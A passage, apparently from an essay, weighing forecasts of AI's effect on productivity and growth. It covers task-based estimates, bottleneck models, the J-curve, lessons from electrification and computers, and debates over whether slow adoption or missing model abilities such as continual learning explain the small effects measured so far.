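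Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate based on earlier technologies. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States around 2000, it would raise annual productivity growth by about 0.8 percentage points. If it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, the increase would be 1.3 points. These estimates don't depend on ratings of tasks, but they assume that AI will resemble those technologies, which is much of what people disagree about.

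### Updating the inputs for 2026

The trials behind both forecasts tested tools from early 2023 or before, and the exposure ratings date from the early years of language models. Acemoglu thought the trials might overstate the gains because they covered tasks that are easy to learn. After allowing for harder tasks, where success depends more on context, he lowered his forecast to less than 0.53%.

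That adjustment was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is now hard to justify assuming that the share of tasks AI can speed up, and the savings on those tasks, will stay fixed for a decade. The best model's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. The researchers who made the original ratings would not have counted many of those projects as tasks that AI could speed up much.

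*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes the formula for leaving out improvements in tasks that machines already do, such as better search results from the same computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, provide some historical support for this objection. They argue that when automation is gradual, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, TFP would hardly have grown by 2023. A forecast that measures the saving once, near the time of the switch, misses most of this gain.

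Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, provide newer inputs. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, measured by labor cost, and that people used it in 10% of the instances of those tasks. If AI can help to review contracts, for example, each contract is an instance. They put the saving at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which means that the cost of an instance falls by 26% to 36%. With a labor share of 60%, the gain in TFP is:

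0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 to 0.45 = about 0.25% to 0.4%

By these estimates, economists should not have expected to see AI's effect in national productivity figures by mid-2026, even though the saving on each task is large.

The result is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues call the 14% conservative, partly because it gives assistive uses of AI only half weight. Their inputs also imply that AI is used in just 1.4% of work, while American workers told the St. Louis Fed researchers that they used it for 6.3% of their work hours. Using 6.3% instead would give a gain of about 1.1% to 1.7%, which would fit the workers' reported time savings better but still be hard to detect in national data.

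Estimates of the saving per task also differ. According to Korinek and colleagues, an estimate based on conversations with Claude is about four times theirs in logarithms, which would mean an 80% cut in time. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's calculations from Claude usage imply 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, compared with about 0.06 in Acemoglu's forecast. People bring Claude the tasks where they expect the most help, so these conversations are a biased sample of work. An 80% saving is plausible for those tasks but would be too high as an average for everything AI could be used for.

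Korinek and colleagues then follow three scenarios to the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The TFP gain is 19 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although no input is more than about three times as large. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more computers and other capital to do the automated work.

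All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting the same share of tasks and people using it in the same share of instances. They already differ in the saving per instance, but their results diverge almost entirely after 2027. This is partly by design, since the researchers based the two shares on current data and attach no probabilities to what follows. But it means the small effects seen so far fit economic growth of 2.4% in 2030 as well as growth of 15.4%.

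### What the remaining work does to the total

The formula is a good approximation when savings are small. When AI takes over whole parts of a job, the slow parts that remain matter more.

A land surveyor spends 28 hours a week measuring and 12 hours, or 30% of her time, writing reports. If AI writes the reports instantly, she can measure for all 40 hours and complete 40 / 28 = 1.43 times as many surveys. However good the AI becomes at writing, her output can't rise by more than about 43% until she can also measure faster.

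Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* uses a simple version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones that covers this case and cases where AI is fast but not instant:

output = 1 / (share not automated + share automated / speedup)

The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level for three levels of AI performance. Acemoglu took the 27% saving from the early trials.

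| Share of work that AI covers | AI cuts time by 27% | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.36 | 9.2 | 100 |

Output rises sharply only when AI is very fast and does nearly all work. An assistant that cuts the time tasks take by 27% would raise output by just over a third, even if people used it for 99% of their work. An AI that did half of all work instantly would only double output, but increasing its share from 90% to 99% would raise output from ten times its original level to 100 times.

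Economists call the slow remaining tasks bottlenecks or weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers do the calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

Charles Jones, who also worked on the papers with Tonetti and Korinek, applies this to the whole economy in two calculations summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Software is about 2% of the economy, so making it free and unlimited would add only about 2% to output. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he puts at half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%.

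That 19% is far below the doubling in the table. One possible reason is that the surveyor could move her spare hours into measuring, whereas a lawyer whose work AI has taken over can't easily start building houses. If nobody moves, the gain depends on how well more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. With x as the share of work that becomes unlimited, the standard model gives:

output = (1 − x)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

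Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. It is close to 0 when people need things in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher when they can easily swap one for another. For x = 50%, output doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises by Jones's 19% if σ is 0.2. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. At 1 or above, this ceiling on output disappears. The 19% is therefore a fairly pessimistic illustration, but it is still striking because an AI that could replace all cognitive labor would be AGI.

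Weak links also tend to become a larger part of the economy over time. As machines make some products cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on products that remain slow and expensive to make. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* relates this shift to the economist William Baumol's work and shows that it can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything. A forecast that fixes each task's share of the economy at today's level leaves it out.

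### Extrapolating from early effects

Suppose AI makes another 10% of an economy's original tasks instant each year, and workers move to the remaining tasks. Output is 11% higher after one year and 43% higher after three. After nine years it is ten times its starting level, whereas projecting the growth of the first three years forward would give only 2.9 times. If the last tenth of the tasks were too hard for AI, output would then stay at ten times its starting level, but the figures from the first three years would be the same whether or not this happened.

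Jones and Tonetti found something similar in a much more detailed model based on American data since 1950. They simulated three futures. In one, machines eventually do every task and income becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, people always have to do a small set of tasks, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves improve. The third is in between. For the first 75 years, output per person looks very similar in all three.

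In the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040. That estimate is fragile, since they call their results very preliminary and measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had done in each period. In January they estimated that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers, but in the March version they lowered this to at least 3.

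The model is also a poor argument for long timelines, because it produces slow growth by assuming that automation continues at roughly its historical pace. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to economists' belief in weak links. But one can accept weak links and still expect rapid growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires, including physical work done by robots. Under that assumption, Jones's model should also produce rapid growth. Bayesian Investor thinks nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about when robots will match human workers.

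How suddenly growth could rise depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. A Windows on Theory post considers a case in which the share of tasks that AI can't do halves every six months, in line with the growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete. AI would then go from covering half of an industry's tasks to 97% in two years, and the ceiling on output would rise from 2 times to 32 times the original level. The post calls this scenario extremely aggressive. The scenario ignores the time firms take to adopt AI, and the automated share of tasks has grown slowly and steadily over the past 80 years. If AI instead automated about 9% of the remaining tasks each year, the same rough model implies that a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution would take one to two decades.

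A small early effect is therefore weak evidence about the size of later effects. Predicting a sharp rise requires knowing which tasks remain and how quickly AI is learning to do them, and national output figures contain almost no information about either. Small effects also give optimists little support, because one would expect them both before a sharp rise and from a technology that never gets past the easy tasks.

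### Output the statistics miss

Some benefits of AI never appear in measured output, such as saved time that workers take as leisure. If the accountant instead uses her 1.6 saved hours to check her clients' returns more carefully and charges the same fee, statisticians will record higher output only if they measure the improvement in quality. Forecasts can also miss such benefits. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast, for example, leaves out changes in product quality and new products.

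GDP also leaves out free services to consumers. If a family pays a translator $200 for a birth certificate, the translation counts toward GDP. If the family uses a free chatbot next time, it still gets a translation, but GDP includes only what it buys with the $200 instead. Korinek and colleagues leave household uses of AI out of their model because these lie largely outside GDP. Most forecasters do the same. Cunningham compared 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025, with estimates of extra annual growth from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He reports that 13 of them did not discuss consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

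Some omissions can make AI look more useful than it is. Acemoglu notes that some new uses of AI may have negative social value. If a company pays for AI that makes misleading advertisements more persuasive, the sales can count as output even though customers are worse off.

Spending on reorganization can make productivity look worse for a time. Suppose a consultancy with 100 staff assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI, and the other 95 become 3% more productive. The firm now produces as much as 95 × 1.03 = 97.9 people did before, so its measured productivity falls by about 2%. The new procedures may be valuable for years, but unlike a new building, they mostly don't count as investment in the national accounts. This uncounted investment produces the initial dip in the productivity J-curve.

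Economists argued in a similar way about the previous wave of digital technology. Aghion and Bunel describe how productivity growth in rich countries fell after the early 2000s, even as smartphones and social networks spread. Some researchers blamed poor measurement. Others thought the new products had mostly improved entertainment, or that a few dominant technology firms had discouraged competitors.

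For AI, one of these omissions, time saved but taken as leisure, has a rough upper limit. American workers reported in 2026 that AI saved them 2.2% of all work hours. Even if they took all those hours as leisure, the statistics would miss only about 2% of output. The value of better quality and free services is harder to bound, and gains in health could matter more to people than either. But mismeasurement is a much better explanation for a missing 1% or 2% of output than for a missing 20%. Windows on Theory expects many of AI's benefits to be missing from GDP, but argues that GDP would still reflect a change as large as the industrial revolution.

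## The case that adoption takes time

Electric motors and computers both changed how most industries work, but people had used each for decades before national productivity grew noticeably faster. Economists call both general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries can use them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. If AI is one too, small effects four years after ChatGPT's release roughly fit this pattern.

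### Electricity in factories

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, even if another layout would have suited the work better.

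Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and finally each machine its own motor.

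This last step did much more than cut the cost of power, because owners could now redesign the factory. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single story. Owners could place machines in the order they were used, and change one department without shutting down the others.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery |
|---|---:|
| 1900 | Less than 5% |
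| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Productivity followed a similar path. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

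*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes a 1990 article on the subject by the economic historian Paul David. David blamed the delay largely on old factories that still worked, since replacing them wasn't profitable. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new designs for many kinds of factory in many places, and electricity was fairly expensive until rates fell during the First World War.

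The surge had causes other than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. British factories also electrified between the wars, but Britain had different labor markets and schools, and the surge there was much smaller. TFP growth in its factories rose only from 0.6% to 1.9% a year.

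### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Three years later, Paul David pointed out that 1900 was about as long after Edison's light bulb as 1990 was after the first microprocessor. He argued that both dates were too early to expect much effect on productivity. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, eight years after Solow's remark, and stayed high for about a decade.

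Solow exaggerated when he wrote that you could see the computer age "everywhere." In 1979, computers provided less than 1% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. David and Wright estimate that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the economy about as far as electricity had spread through factories at the start of the 20th century. AI may also be less widespread than it looks, since Americans still use it for only a small share of their work hours.

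### The productivity J-curve

Slow adoption can explain why productivity doesn't rise after a new technology arrives, but sometimes productivity seems to fall. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains this by hidden investment. Staff who redesign procedures, as in the earlier consultancy example, create something of lasting value, but the accounts mostly count visible investment, such as machines.

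Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. It assigns some of them to redesign its work around AI. Each worker's year of redesign is worth one unit, the same as the output they give up.

| Year | Staff on the redesign | Output per remaining worker | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
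| 2 | 10 | 1.06 | 95 | 105 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.12 | 106 | 111 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.15 | 115 | 115 |

In the first year, measured output falls by 10%, although the staff are doing work of the same value as before. In the fourth year, measured output rises by 8% and the fuller measure by only 3%, because the last five people have returned to their usual jobs. Measured productivity therefore looks too weak at first and improves too quickly later. TFP overstates the later improvement even more, because the new procedures help produce the output but don't count as capital.

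For a whole economy, the approximate error is:

understatement of TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment as a share of output × (growth of that investment − growth of capital)

If companies spend $2 on reorganization for every visible $1, visible investment is 1% of output, and it grows by 30% a year while capital grows by 5%, the understatement is:

2 × 1% × (30% − 5%) = 0.5 percentage points a year

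That is larger than the effect of about 0.3 points a year that American workers' reported time savings imply, so a J-curve could in principle hide all of AI's effect so far. But hidden investment produces a J-curve only while investment is growing faster than capital. Companies' research and development involves a lot of hidden investment, but that investment has grown steadily for decades, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it hardly distorts the productivity figures.

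Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much larger errors for software and, to a lesser extent, computer hardware. After correcting for hidden investment, they estimated that total factor productivity (TFP) was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. They inferred the hidden investment from stock prices, assuming that investors who value a company above its visible assets are paying for hidden ones. But investors may also be paying for a monopoly, or be too optimistic, so the estimate could easily be too high.

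The J-curve also doesn't guarantee a later boom, because the model assumes that hidden investment is worth what it costs. If the redesign in the example had failed completely, measured output in the first year would still have been 90.

### Manufacturers that used earlier AI

The best direct evidence of an early dip comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their AI use in 2017 and 2021. The technologies included machine vision and software for predicting sales or equipment failures, but not the language models that came later. About 23% of factories used AI in 2021.

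Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in McElheran and colleagues' index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate AI's effect on factories close to the line between adopting and not adopting, gave a loss of about 44%. The researchers don't consider that figure typical, and it is probably better evidence that losses occurred than of their size.

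The factories also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were reorganizing production. Older factories lost the most. About half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production problems, and they may never regain the benefits of those practices. The dip was a real loss of output, not just a statistical error.

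Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. However, the later results cover only businesses that survived, which makes adopters look better if AI helped put some of them out of business. The researchers also didn't know exactly when each business adopted AI, so they couldn't follow businesses through the dip and recovery. The study is fairly good evidence that AI can disrupt production, but weaker evidence that the gains eventually make up for the losses.

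### Three lags

"Adoption takes time" can refer to three delays. Firms take time to adopt a technology and then to reorganize around it, and researchers take time to get and publish data on the results.

The first delay has been short for chatbots, which Humlum and Vestergaard say workers took up faster than any other new technology. Reorganization, which in factories meant moving the machines, takes longer because people can't do it alone, as the Copilot trial suggested. A law firm that wants AI to draft contracts must decide which files it can read, who checks the drafts, what to charge clients and how to train juniors who no longer write first drafts.

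The third delay has no effect on the economy, but it has a large effect on what anyone can know about it.

| Study | Latest data | Published | Age of data in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| McElheran and colleagues on AI use in factories | 2021 | December 2025 | 5 years |
| Copilot trial at 66 firms | October 2024 | 2025 | 2 years |
| Humlum and Vestergaard on Danish workers | December 2024 | March 2026 | 2 years |
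| Danish central bank on early adopters | Late 2025 | 2026 | 1 year |
| ADP payroll records | June 2026 | 2026 | 6 months |

The Danish worker study's data were 15 months old when it appeared. They end before AI could complete more than a few percent of freelance projects, so the study measures the effects of models that could do far less than current ones.

This delay can't explain everything. The payroll records run to June 2026 and the official productivity figures to September, yet both show small or unclear effects. Only slow adoption, slow reorganization or limits in the models themselves can account for that.

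### Who expects slow change

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal" too, and mean that people will adapt to AI as they did to those. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, quotes their forecast that transformative effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades".

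They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens as law firms come to use the tool widely. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Early adoption has clearly happened, so the argument for slow change now depends mostly on adaptation.

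The argument does not depend on AI progress being slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved toward their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood that view. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

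In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The organization will study, among other things, the prospects for self-improving AI. They called advanced AI transformative, but said the speed of human and organizational change would limit the pace of the transformation more than progress in the models would. This forecast about society is compatible with AGI by 2030, though people often cite "normal technology" as if it ruled that out.

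In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, the economist Robin Hanson expects AI to take decades to noticeably change GDP growth or the share of people who work, because businesses will have to reorganize. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades for the same reason. He considers the current boom the fourth since 1900 in which stock prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together, and expects it to end in a bust like the others.

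Hanson quotes an opposing view from Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, who expects generative AI to have its effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that creating value with AI takes much more than that. So far, AI has spread as fast as McAfee would expect, but its measured effects are small, which fits Hanson's view.

Hanson says he doesn't need to follow the technical details to see the big picture. That protects his forecast from hype, but it also means he would have made the same forecast for an AI that helps accountants as for one that can replace them, even though the two could spread at very different speeds.

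### Why the same lag fits short timelines

Slow adoption of one invention doesn't necessarily delay the next. Reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885. Someone in 1900 who judged them by factory productivity would have concluded that they didn't work very well, when the main problem was that factories had not changed.

The delays can also add up. Suppose firms take a year to adopt a new model and two years to reorganize around it, and researchers take another 15 months to publish the results. If a laboratory completed AGI in January 2030, the newest published evidence about reorganized firms would concern models from about October 2025. Economists might still be accurately reporting small effects, and their studies could show the same results if AGI were instead 30 years away.

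How widely a technology is used can affect how fast it improves. Electricity became cheaper partly because utilities built larger power stations and networks, which they could do only with enough customers. Very slow adoption could likewise delay AGI by reducing AI companies' sales. But Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so weak demand does not look like the main constraint.

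### How well the comparison holds

The lag should be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because companies mostly don't have to replace working equipment, which was one of the main causes of the delay in electrification. A factory owner in 1905 had to scrap a working steam plant to get the full benefit of electric motors, while an office can subscribe to an AI model and keep its computers. The AI industry does need new data centers, much as electricity needed power stations, but the companies that use AI don't have to build them.

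AI may also help companies adopt it. A coding agent can connect a model to a company's databases, rewrite old software and draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. This should shorten the technical part of reorganization. It will help less with decisions about who is responsible for mistakes or which department loses staff. An AI that could do entire jobs might need much less reorganization than one that assists workers.

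Experience helps later adopters too. British industry started late with large-scale electric power but had caught up with the United States by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright attribute this to copying a developed technology instead of repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Firms that adopt AI in 2028 may be able to copy what worked elsewhere. New firms can skip the conversion, and the younger factories in McElheran's study lost less than the older ones. If new firms can take customers from old ones quickly, an industry could change faster than its existing companies do.

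However, fast take-up of chatbots may be a misleading sign of how soon large productivity gains will come. An employee who uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings is like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old drive shafts. Factories reached that stage fairly early, but the large gains came decades later.

The comparison also has a selection problem. Historians study electricity and computers because they turned out to matter. Many inventions that never mattered had small early effects too, so small effects don't show that AI belongs with the successes. In their own comparison with computers, David and Wright thought history showed that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge had to follow.

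### What would count against a lag

Almost any weak result fits the claim that adoption takes time, unless its proponents say what they expect to see. One prediction is that gains should grow as people and firms become more experienced, even without better models. The evidence for this is weak so far, because the average time saving that American users report in a survey has hardly changed since late 2024. The survey has limits, but a strong learning effect should probably have shown up by now.

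Firms that have already reorganized should also pull ahead of similar firms that haven't, and new firms with no old procedures to replace should do especially well. If companies founded around AI were no more productive than their older rivals after several years, slow reorganization would be a poor explanation for the small effects. Firms should also show signs of reorganizing, such as spending on training and staff time. In a summary of their J-curve research, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) suggest that a technology that doesn't lead to significant hidden investment is not a general-purpose technology, at least at that point.

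The timing of gains can help separate slow adoption from limits in the models. If output rises gradually while the models stay the same, firms are learning to use what they have, but if it jumps when a better model comes out, the old model was limiting output. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. For those programmers, at least, the limits of earlier models had held back the gains more than a lack of time to adapt.

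The explanation that adoption takes time should also include a date by which effects are expected. Manufacturing productivity surged 36 years after the first electric motor in a factory, and national productivity about 25 years after the microprocessor. If AI is spreading much faster than those technologies, its effects should appear much sooner. If firms that use AI heavily and reorganized in 2025 and 2026 still produce no more than similar firms by 2030, this explanation will be much weaker than it is now.

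## The case that the models lack necessary abilities

Some people doubt that slow adoption explains much. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called it "cope", a comforting excuse for the fact that the models can't yet do most jobs. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which he interviews AI researchers. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies take on new employees all the time, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive.
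2. An AI as able as an employee would be easier to take on. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the company could run more copies of it.
3. Companies are not taking on AI workers on anything like the scale at which they hire people.
4. So current models are not as able as employees.

He had made a similar point six months earlier for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He wrote that large firms had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models, not because managers were too set in their ways.

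Patel credits Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, with a similar comparison. Byrnes argues that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and that AGI could do whatever they do to manage it. His definition of AGI is broader than the one used here. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he describes a system that could found and run companies, do research, learn new skills, and operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. He thinks economists are wrong to treat such a system as one more tool for workers.

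"Immediately" is too strong, because an economy can leave real ability unused for years. A skilled foreign surgeon, for example, can't operate without a local license. Patel gave a partial answer to this in a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He said that if existing companies didn't want a large supply of brilliant AI workers, the AIs could start their own companies. The law might require a human founder, but many people would volunteer.

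The argument works well against the view that AI as able as an employee already exists and companies are just slow to hire it, but few people hold that view. One reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the more reasonable people with short timelines don't claim AGI is here, and Amodei told Patel that he doesn't think it is either. The slow spread of today's models therefore can't show how far off AGI is. Patel himself still expected AGI within "the next decade or two", defining it roughly as AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

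The argument also doesn't rule out slow adoption of weaker AI. If a model can do 60% of a bookkeeper's job, her employer can't simply replace her with it. Someone has to decide which tasks to give the model, who checks its work and who does the rest, so missing abilities are part of the reason adoption takes time.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job, which AI researchers call continual learning. Developers fix a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, before releasing it. The model can use what it reads during a session, but it keeps nothing afterward unless someone saves notes for it. By contrast, a new employee may be of little use for months and then become very valuable because she has learned how the place works.

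Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. The researcher was probably right, but Patel objects that it wouldn't be worth the trouble. Someone would have to train the model on how this particular lab prepares its slides, then train it again for the lab's next small task.

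Suppose collecting and labeling the images costs $10,000, and the finished model saves the biologist an hour a week. If her time costs $50 an hour, the model takes almost four years to pay for itself. An assistant could learn the task from a short explanation and a few examples.

Patel saw further evidence in AI companies' heavy spending on practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this training would be pointless if the models were about to learn like people. He accepted that common tools are worth teaching once, but most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company.

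Amodei told Patel that Anthropic isn't trying to teach its models every skill. It trains them on many tasks so that they improve at tasks they haven't seen, much as earlier models gained general abilities from reading large amounts of text. The spending is consistent with both views. A reader of Patel's essay suggested a better test, which is whether models trained in more environments learn new tasks faster after release.

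According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that this is a major obstacle, while Amodei disagreed. Amodei thinks a model may not need to change its weights if it can read enough during a session. He points out that a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, would take a person days or weeks to read.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel explains why he doubts that longer sessions will be enough. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token that the model has read takes up 320 kilobytes of memory while the session lasts. A million tokens would therefore need:

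1,000,000 × 320 kilobytes = 320 gigabytes

The model itself takes up only about 140 gigabytes. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so watching a colleague edit video for 1,000 hours would take a billion. This is why a model would need to compress what it has learned, as people do. Learning within a session could still work, because newer designs need less memory and the model doesn't have to keep a complete record.

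One possible method is to train the original model to make the same predictions as a copy that has the whole session in its context. This stores what was learned in the model's weights, so the developer can discard the record of the session. Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work with someone for a week and keep what it had learned if that person was satisfied. This may be well short of a human's ability to learn, which he had thought in December 2025 that AI might need another 5 to 10 years to match.

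Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers this a systems problem more than a learning problem. He expected that giving models better-organized information would produce something that feels like rapid adaptation, perhaps in 2027.

Programming gives some support to both sides. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the company's code. Patel replied that code is a written record of what a newcomer needs to learn, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have one. The record is incomplete even in programming. Developers in METR's first trial said that early-2025 models lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

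Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a similar problem in 2025. While he was writing a small version of ChatGPT, about 8,000 lines of code, the models kept trying to replace a component he had built himself with the standard one. Karpathy compared AI agents to interns who mostly can't do the job yet, and thought it would take about a decade to fix this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, recounts this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Mowshowitz thinks a decade is much too long, partly because developers had put remarkably little effort into giving models better memory.

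### Why a person stays in the loop

Even an AI that is usually right can make rare mistakes that are too costly to leave unchecked. A simple model of a translation firm shows how this can limit the gains. A person takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences and costs $60 an hour, or $18,000 in total. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours, plus the time to redo any wrong sentences. Each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business, and the machine itself costs almost nothing. The two ways of using it therefore cost:

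machine with a checker = $6,000 + error rate × $18,000

machine alone = error rate × 5,000 × $50

| Sentences the machine gets right | Person alone | Machine with a checker | Machine alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | $18,000 | $18,600 | $175,000 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 |

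At 30% accuracy the machine is useless, although it translates 1,500 sentences correctly. At 97% accuracy the firm still pays for 109 hours of human work on each book, but at 98% it pays for none. If mistakes cost ten times as much, as they might in instructions for a medicine, the firm would keep the checker until accuracy passed 99.7%.

This model doesn't by itself explain very small effects, because a 90% accurate machine already cuts a firm's costs by more than half. The savings stay small only if accuracy is low or checking is slow. Checking a legal opinion, for example, might take 250 hours instead of 100 if the checker has to repeat much of the research. At 93% accuracy, the firm would then save only about 10% and still need 271 hours of human work. At 94%, it would be cheaper to accept the mistakes and use no human work.

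Real firms would change less suddenly because their tasks differ in difficulty and in how much harm mistakes do, but small savings could still come shortly before large ones.

Software also shows how much AI's usefulness depends on how easily its work can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes a forecast for the end of 2026 about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. According to the forecast, AI will succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person years, but will reach 90% reliability only on tasks that would take hours or days. A 50% success rate can be enough when a quick, accurate test can pick out the attempts that worked. Four independent attempts would have a 94% chance of producing at least one success, but a company can't make four attempts at the same negotiation with a supplier.

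### Tools and permission

A model can also have an ability that nobody can use because the right tool doesn't exist. Programmers had to copy code to and from Claude's chat window by hand until Claude Code made this unnecessary. The reader who replied to Patel argued that if nobody had built coding agents, Patel would now be claiming that the models were useless for coding. Other jobs may still lack similar tools. Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he works out how to get AI to do something, the problem is solved for good.

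This is a good reason not to treat low use as a direct measure of ability. But better tools were only part of what happened in programming. Demirer and colleagues measured gains among early users of Claude Code, and those gains jumped when a stronger model came out.

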